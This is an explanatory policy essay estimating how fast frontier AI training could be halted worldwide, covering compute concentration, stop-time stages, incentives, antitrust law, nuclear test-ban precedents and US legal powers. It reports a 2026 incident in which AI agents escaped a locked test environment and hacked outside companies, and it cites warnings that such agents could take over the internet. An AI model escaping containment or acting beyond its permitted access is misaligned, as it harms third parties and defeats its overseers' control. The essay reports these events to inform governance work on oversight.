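# How quickly frontier AI training could be halted worldwide

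## What would have to stop and how the time is counted

A worldwide halt to frontier AI training would stop the computing work that produces the most capable AI models. Companies could keep running models they have already trained. Some AI companies, researchers and legislators want governments to be able to impose such a halt, or a milder slowdown, if AI development starts to look too dangerous. No one has ever attempted a worldwide halt, so any estimate of how quickly it could happen has to be based on estimates for the separate steps.

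Writers define "halt" differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "Halt" for a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. It uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments impose a halt on demand. The distinction is useful even for a halt that covers only training, because a government that decides to stop may first have to build that machinery, and the time this takes is part of the delay.

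### How a frontier model is trained

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce a likely continuation of an input text. Training is the search for good weights, and it has two main phases.

In pretraining, software feeds the model batches of text from the web, books and computer code. It compares the model's guess at each next word with the actual word, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this over trillions of words. A single chip would take too long, so the developer splits the work across many thousands of chips, which exchange results over fast links after every step. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training. Stopping a run therefore loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, and the developer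 can resume from there whenever it has the chips.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A large part of the computing in this phase goes into producing the attempts, when the model runs much as it would for a customer.

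Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and one copy of the model needs only a small group of chips, so a company can serve its customers from many copies in many places. Training and inference are clearly different in definition but harder to tell apart in a data center, because the same chips do both and reinforcement learning includes so much inference.

A halt that stopped only the big training runs could leave most of a company's research chips working. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of its models. Epoch sees the same pattern at other companies. If frontier training means training intended to produce models at or beyond the best existing capability,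 many of these experiments fall outside it, although they help a company make its next big run more efficient.

### The chips and the buildings

The chips are specialized processors, mostly from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own. One Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence. Each H100 draws roughly as much power as an average American home. By the same account, training one of the most powerful models took more than 100,000 chips running for months.

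Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single H100. The conversion matters because a building full of older or weaker chips can use more electricity than another building but do less computation.

The chips sit in data centers, which for Epoch's purposes are groups of buildings usually less than 10 km apart with a common owner or operator. These were the five largest by power in Epoch AI's estimates of late November 2026:

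| Site | Owner or operator | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together the five account for more than a quarter of the computing power capacity, in megawatts, of the 99 sites that Epoch follows. The estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and they change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Epoch thinks about four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An operator can also divide a data center among many jobs and several customers,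 so a list of sites is not enough to identify the training runs that would have to stop.

### Who uses the compute, and where it is

Five American developers have the most computing power for frontier work. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These medians add up to about 6.1 million, but the ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier models and other business such as advertising and cloud rental.

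That is a minority of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already installed and working. The frontier developers' share of working chips would then be a little under 40 percent. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems and many other uses.

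Only some of the 6.1 million was doing research or training. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. If the other four did the same, which is a guess, about 3 million H100-equivalents went to research and training, or a fifth of the working total. A halt would thus not affect most of the world's AI chips. These figures are for 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and on that trend the totals for December 2026 would be around three times as large.

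OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. SpaceXAI built its own sites but has agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. An order to stop could therefore go to the developer that runs the training or to the company that owns the machines, which are often different firms.

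AI compute is just as concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 study of customs records, which found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. The American share is rising. It was 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18 percent, because it relies more on weaker ones. One large Chinese site, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 5 to 6 percent of the compute at Colossus 2.

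The European Union hosted less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana.

The Gulf's share is harder to estimate. In Epoch's customs data, it falls somewhere within the roughly 18 percent that went to neither the United States nor China, which also includes the shares of Europe, India, Japan and everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. The Emirati figure alone is four times the present capacity of Colossus 2, but announced capacity can't be used for training until it is built, so the region matters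 less for a halt in 2026 than it may for one in 2030.

The speed of a halt depends more on how training is distributed than on how chips are, and training is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the training compute of the models in Epoch's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The database is incomplete, but only a large omission would change the conclusion that two governments could reach most of the relevant machines or the companies using them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek trail the best American models, but a halt could hardly leave them out, because they are close enough that they would eventually take the lead if they kept training while American developers stopped.

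### Three meanings of "stopped"

A company can announce that it has stopped training in the time it takes to write a statement. The company may be sincere and still wrong, because a large developer has many teams running jobs in many places, some on rented chips.

A halt can mean that no chip is working on a frontier run, in either pretraining or RL, and that none resumes the work elsewhere. The second condition is needed because a developer could end a run in Texas, copy the checkpoint and continue training on rented chips in Malaysia.

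Finally, a halt can be verified, meaning that other governments can confirm it without trusting the party that declared it. Machines may have been idle for weeks before outsiders can confirm this, and until then a suspicious rival has as much reason to keep training as if they were still running. Much of the disagreement about how quickly training could be halted probably comes from people having different end states in mind. Someone thinking of the announcement will answer in hours, while someone thinking of confirmation may answer in months or years.

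### Stop time

Stop time is the time from the event that prompts a halt until a stated share of frontier training compute has stopped training. It refers to the machines, not to the announcement. For any one developer it has four parts:

stop time = detection + decision + legal order + execution

Detection runs from the event itself, say an AI system that escapes its operators' control or a test that reveals a dangerous ability, until the people who could act on it know about it. Decision is the time they take to agree that training should stop. The legal order is the time a government needs to turn that decision into an instruction that binds the company; if the company stops voluntarily, this part is zero. Execution covers saving the checkpoints, ending the jobs and, where a company refuses, cutting off its access to chips or power. For a verified halt there is a fifth part:

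verified stop time = stop time + verification

An official who counts from the signing of the order will report a much faster halt than someone who counts from the event, because the first count leaves out the time spent detecting the event and deciding to order a halt.

The total time can be shorter than the sum of the stages because some of them can overlap. Lawyers can draft an order while ministers are still arguing, and engineers can rehearse the shutdown before either has finished. The total can also be longer, since a court that suspends an order sends the process back a stage. Governments may also wait for one another. If Beijing will not decide to stop until it can confirm that American companies have, its decision has to wait for the American halt to be verified, and the time each country takes must be added together.

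Developers and governments would act at different speeds, so a worldwide halt takes as long as the slowest major actor. If four companies stop in a day but a fifth, with a comparable stock of chips, continues for six months, the halt takes six months.

### Why the last few percent take longest

There is no single cutoff for when a halt is too slow or when the remaining training is too small to matter, so it helps to give stop time as the time until 50, 90 and 99 percent of frontier training compute has stopped. These times can be far apart. Suppose, as an invented example, that four developers and one hidden project do all the world's frontier training, and that the stages take the following numbers of days.

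| Actor | Share of compute | Detection | Decision | Legal order | Execution | Stop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stops voluntarily | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 days |
| B, waits for an order | 30% | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 days |
| C, in a rival country | 17% | 5 | 45 | 8 | 2 | 60 days |
| D, resists | 7.5% | 5 | 120 | 60 | 15 | 200 days |
| Hidden project | 0.5% | – | – | – | – | never |

On day 3 only 45 percent has stopped. B's compliance on day 9 brings the total to 75 percent, so the time to stop 50 percent is nine days. C brings it to 92 percent on day 60, and D to 99.5 percent on day 200. The halt therefore takes nine days, two months or more than six months, depending on what share has to stop. If B could act twice as fast, the first figure would fall by half and the other two would not change. If the hidden project had 2 percent of the compute instead of half a percent, with D's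 share smaller to match, the total would never reach 99 percent.

How complete a halt must be depends on what the remaining chips could do. A rough estimate puts 3 million H100-equivalents in research and training at the end of 2025. Halting 90 percent of them would leave 300,000, well above the 100,000 that *If Anyone Builds It* gives as the scale of a cutting-edge run, so one determined developer could still carry on at the frontier. Halting 99 percent would leave 30,000, which is too few by that measure. But better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer chips, so the number needed will fall.

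A claim to have stopped 99 percent also requires knowing the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its public database covered 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. The rest probably includes many older and smaller sites poorly suited to a frontier run, and governments can find out more than an outside research group can. Even so, undeclared compute, meaning chips unknown to the authorities enforcing a halt, affects the 99 percent figure far more than the other two figures.

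### Sparing inference

A government could avoid some of these difficulties by switching off everything, including finished models, but this would be expensive. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would bring in about $2 billion a month. Businesses that rely on the models would also lose money. A halt that spares inference would preserve most of that income, and companies would mainly lose the head start that their next models would have given them.

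A halt that lets inference continue is much harder to check than one that shuts down every AI data center. In a full shutdown, any AI data center that still draws power and gives off heat is in violation, and satellites can detect the heat. If inference may continue, the building stays warm, and the chips and saved checkpoints remain ready for use. Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing, which is harder because RL training includes long stretches of ordinary inference. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the problem "a challenge, but not an insurmountable one" and says that, with today's chips, checking would probably require physical access, such as inspectors taking measurements inside the data center.

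Governments could confirm a total shutdown quickly, but they would probably hesitate much longer before ordering one than before halting only training, which would be harder to verify.

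## Getting companies and governments to agree on a halt

The decision stage of a halt ends when enough of the people who could stop training agree to do so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta together hold 90 percent of the compute of the five leading American developers. Once Chinese developers are counted, stopping 90 percent of frontier training worldwide would probably require all five American companies to agree, and stopping 99 percent would require China to agree as well.

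The American and Chinese governments also have to agree. Each may be able to compel its own companies to halt (see the next section), but may wait for the other before it tries.

### Why no one wants to stop alone

Suppose two equally strong developers can each either halt or keep training. If only one trains, it gains a lead worth 5 points and the other loses 5. Training also creates a risk of disaster for both. The expected harm to each from that risk is 2 points if one trains and 4 if both do. These numbers are invented.

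| | B halts | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| **A trains** | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

A does better by training whether B halts (3 instead of 0) or trains (−4 instead of −7). B faces the same choice, so both train and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by halting together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to the American companies. Experts interviewed by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* say that a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals.

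A serious accident could change the payoffs. For example, it might convince both developers that the expected loss from a disaster is 6 points if one of them trains and 10 if both do.

| | B halts | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −11, −1 |
| **A trains** | −1, −11 | −10, −10 |

After the accident, A does better to halt if B halts (0 against −1) and to train if B trains (−10 against −11). With these numbers, A should halt if it thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to halt. Before the accident, A would have done better to train even if it were certain that B would halt.

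Better checking can help even without an accident. In the original table, if A cheats on a joint halt and B discovers this early and restarts, A gets −4 instead of 3. Cheating is then worse for A on average than complying once the chance of early discovery exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. Penalties also reduce what a cheater can gain.

Halting alone makes sense for a developer only if the danger added by its own training outweighs the value to it of the lead it would lose. OpenAI may have been in this position for a while in July 2026, when it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

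A halt would involve more than two parties, and they are not equally strong. It would preserve the leader's advantage, so a company that is behind gives up more by joining. The leader might also exaggerate a danger to hold the others back. Rules for when a halt starts and ends are therefore as hard to negotiate as the halt itself.

Public appeals have done little to change these incentives. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that this was because none of the companies could be confident that the others would follow.

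### The calls for pacing in 2026

The 2026 appeals came from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead quotes its conditions, which are demanding. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

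On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their one request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They worry mainly that AI systems will soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that progress will then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

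The statement's website lists 1,171 signers, and press reports give more than 1,200. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. This is unusually strong backing from fierce competitors, but the signers don't commit their employers to anything, and they give no trigger, speed limit or date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later.

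On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators say they turned to the companies because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

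Amodei published his own plan nine days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also warns that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the OpenAI breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposes three steps:

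1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

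Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies use the time for safety work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The most prominent supporter of pacing among the company heads therefore opposes a halt under present conditions, and an agreement on pacing would still leave the companies to decide whether to stop.

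### The replies, and what is binding

Within two days of the September essay, leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei on the related issues of China and openly released models. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the two men as having been on opposite sides all year.

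The Trump administration was hostile to at least one part of the plan, an exemption from competition law that would let companies coordinate. On September 15 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and left AI policy to the president. The administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

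Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate," and he doubts that a company can justify racing to build superintelligence by setting a good example on the way.

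None of the following measures obliges anyone to stop training. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is the nearest thing so far to a planned partial halt. But Anthropic imposed these measures on itself and can withdraw them, and the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The White House accord of September is also voluntary. In California, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with AI "speed limits," according to *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026), but it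 is not yet law.

### Competition law

American companies that agree to stop training together face a legal risk that a company stopping alone does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by showing a good purpose. An agreement among competitors to stop developing products closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

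*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on their own similar models. Work resumes only after an investigation and new safety measures. The paper describes four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

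| Version | Why developers pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after a failed test | No one, apart from whistleblowers | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The developers themselves | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | Largely none |

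Voluntary pausing is the safest option legally because each developer decides for itself, but for the same reason a developer cannot count on the others to pause. A contract would give more assurance, but Felstead explains that the features that make a pause work (commitments, notifications, checks and penalties) also prove that an agreement exists.

Alaga and Schuett expect fewer antitrust difficulties if each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, though they note that they are not experts in antitrust. Felstead finds this arrangement more defensible than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output. I think his objection is stronger in terms of economic effect, however the contracts are written.

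A safety motive may not be a defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. A court might see catastrophic AI risk differently, but Felstead notes that a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

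By September 21, nine days after Amodei's first essay, AI users had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* explains that the plaintiffs, from Florida and California, treat the companies' public support for pacing as an illegal agreement to slow development. The suit may fail, since companies can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, but it still gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing a halt with one another.

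The companies have little official guidance. In 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, and they did not ask for comments on new ones until February 23, 2026 (Amato 2026, *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*). In November, most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

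In an emergency, antitrust clearance could come quickly. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about pandemic-related cooperation within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and the Justice Department issued its first such letter in early April. Such a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, but it would probably be enough for companies that already wanted to halt. Without an emergency, companies could wait many months for new guidelines, and longer for a statute.

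A scheme agreed in advance would save most of this time. With a mutual auditor in place, the decision could take only the few days needed to confirm a failed test and notify the other developers. But the scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett covers only models similar to the one that failed, and it doesn't specify how similar a model must be to be covered or how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause. Companies would have to settle both points and then extend the pause to all frontier training.

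### Washington and Beijing

American companies and officials fear that a halt that excluded China would let China take the lead, and Axios reports that Chinese models with openly released weights are catching up.

The US and Chinese governments have a channel for discussing AI. They held their first official talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomes these steps in a footnote to his second essay.

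A hotline could cut the time it takes one government to learn of an accident in the other country from days to hours. It would do less to speed up the decision to halt, because the two governments would still have to agree on which training the halt covers, when training may resume and how each can check on the other. They have published no agreement on any of these points.

The United States and China also want different things. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. China would see a halt on those terms as preserving an American lead that the controls help to maintain. It might well ask for looser controls in return, and the United States would then have to decide whether to loosen them to get a faster agreement.

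### How long nuclear rivals took

The closest precedents are the American, British and Soviet efforts to stop nuclear testing. Fallout from an American test in the Pacific in March 1954 alarmed much of the world, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing a month later. The three powers did not stop until November 1958.

The last steps toward a halt in nuclear testing were faster. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing. In July and August, experts from both blocs met in Geneva for seven weeks and concluded that a network of control posts could detect most tests. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on October 31, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet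 Union resumed testing in September and held its last test on November 3.

The fixed starting date of the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium encouraged a rush to test beforehand. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before it began. AI developers with a few weeks' notice of a halt could similarly speed up their most important training runs by moving chips from other work.

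The informal moratorium on nuclear testing that began in 1958 lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it on September 1, 1961, after a day or two of public notice, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. An AI developer with saved checkpoints could resume training at least as quickly.

Negotiators then needed another crisis and a narrower goal to reach an agreement. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow, which opened on July 15 and produced a treaty text in ten days. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. It took effect on October 10.

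| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet suspension, March 31, 1958 | Last test before the moratorium, November 3, 1958 | 217 days |
| Eisenhower's offer, August 22, 1958 | Last test before the moratorium, November 3, 1958 | 73 days |
| Start of formal talks, October 31, 1958 | Agreed treaty text, July 25, 1963 | 57 months |
| End of the Cuban missile crisis, October 28, 1962 | Agreed treaty text, July 25, 1963 | 270 days |
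| Kennedy's announcement, June 10, 1963 | Agreed treaty text, July 25, 1963 | 45 days |

The short intervals of 45 and 73 days start from a leader's public offer, and diplomats or experts had done much of the work by then. Negotiators on AI would start with less preparation, and a training run would be harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. But leaders can act before they have a treaty. In September 1991, about five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about the control of Soviet nuclear weapons, President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

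### How long the decision might take

A shared alarm here means an event that convinces both American and Chinese leaders that further training endangers their own countries. The OpenAI breach did not have that effect. It helped prompt an employee statement within a week, but more than four months later even the American companies had no binding agreement to slow down.

If the governments shared the same alarm, they would probably take between 10 days and 4 months to agree on a halt. It could take as little as 10 days if the leaders spoke directly and announced parallel halts, leaving the details for later, much as Bush and Gorbachev did. A dispute over inspections or export controls could stretch it to 4 months. About two months seems most likely, given that the nuclear cases took 45 and 73 days. The American companies alone could probably agree in one to four weeks if the government quickly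 assured them that it would not prosecute.

Without a shared alarm, the two governments would need roughly 12 to 60 months to agree, and they may never do so. The high end is close to the 57 months between the first formal nuclear test ban talks and the treaty text. Even the low end is as long as the longest period Amodei gave in his September warning about AI agents taking over the internet.

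## Legal powers to order a halt in the United States, China and the European Union

After leaders decide on a halt, an official has to sign an order that legally binds a company. Signing takes minutes, but finding a statute that covers the order and drafting the order to fit it takes longer. The order then normally stays in force until a court suspends it, so a government can act within a day on weak legal grounds and have the order suspended a few weeks later.

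The American powers matter most, because the five leading developers are all American. Congress has not passed a law for stopping training runs, so the president would have to use a statute written for another purpose. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the possible statutes and concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. An order to stop training is simpler than a licensing system, but it would have to use the same statutes.

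### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has not ordered a company to stop training, but it has forced one to withdraw finished models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

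Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic that applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In the letter, he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction, and it takes effect at once, without the public comment period that new regulations usually require. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the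 department's export bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

Two weeks after the letter, Commerce let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

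The letter also seems to have influenced OpenAI, which did not receive it. On June 26 the company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to release the model widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that the president's June 2 executive order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. A White House request might therefore stop a training run before government lawyers finished writing an order.

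### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 clearly lets the Commerce Department stop chips, or a copy of a model's weights, from leaving the country. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The department could probably use this rule to keep a developer's foreign researchers from accessing the weights.

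It is much less clear that using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the June order. The regulation cited in the order concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and someone who prompts a model over the internet doesn't see its weights.

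The government could reply that foreign companies extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on many of the old one's answers. But under the rules, sharing a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation probably shouldn't count for more, according to Harvard Law Review. Rozenshtein suggests that some dangerous outputs might themselves be controlled technology, but that theory would support a filter on those outputs more easily than a ban on the whole model.

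None of these theories covers a training run, because an American company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. If a company employs foreign researchers, losing them might cripple its team, but its chips could keep working. Export controls are more useful against countries that refuse to join a halt, because Commerce can cut off their supply of new American chips by letter, although the chips they already have would still run.

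Companies would have trouble challenging an export order in court because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. A challenger has to argue that the order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the department's powers. This makes export orders the hardest to overturn, but they are also among the least suited to stopping training inside the United States.

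### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, fits a domestic halt better. It gives the president two main powers over private companies. He can require them to fill defense orders before others. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary to promote the national defense, according to the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*.

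The president has delegated both powers, and the Commerce secretary administers the system under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*. The president can change the delegation with a signature. In September 2026, Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use some of the energy powers independently, as *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports.

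*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the US government's power to make companies fill defense orders before others as well established. In principle, the government could use this power to rent the chips that developers train on. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents used for research and training at the end of 2025 would cost about $4.3 billion a month. But the government would need a real defense use for the chips. A developer that doesn't rent out its chips could also refuse the order, because the regulations normally let a company reject orders for a service it doesn't supply.

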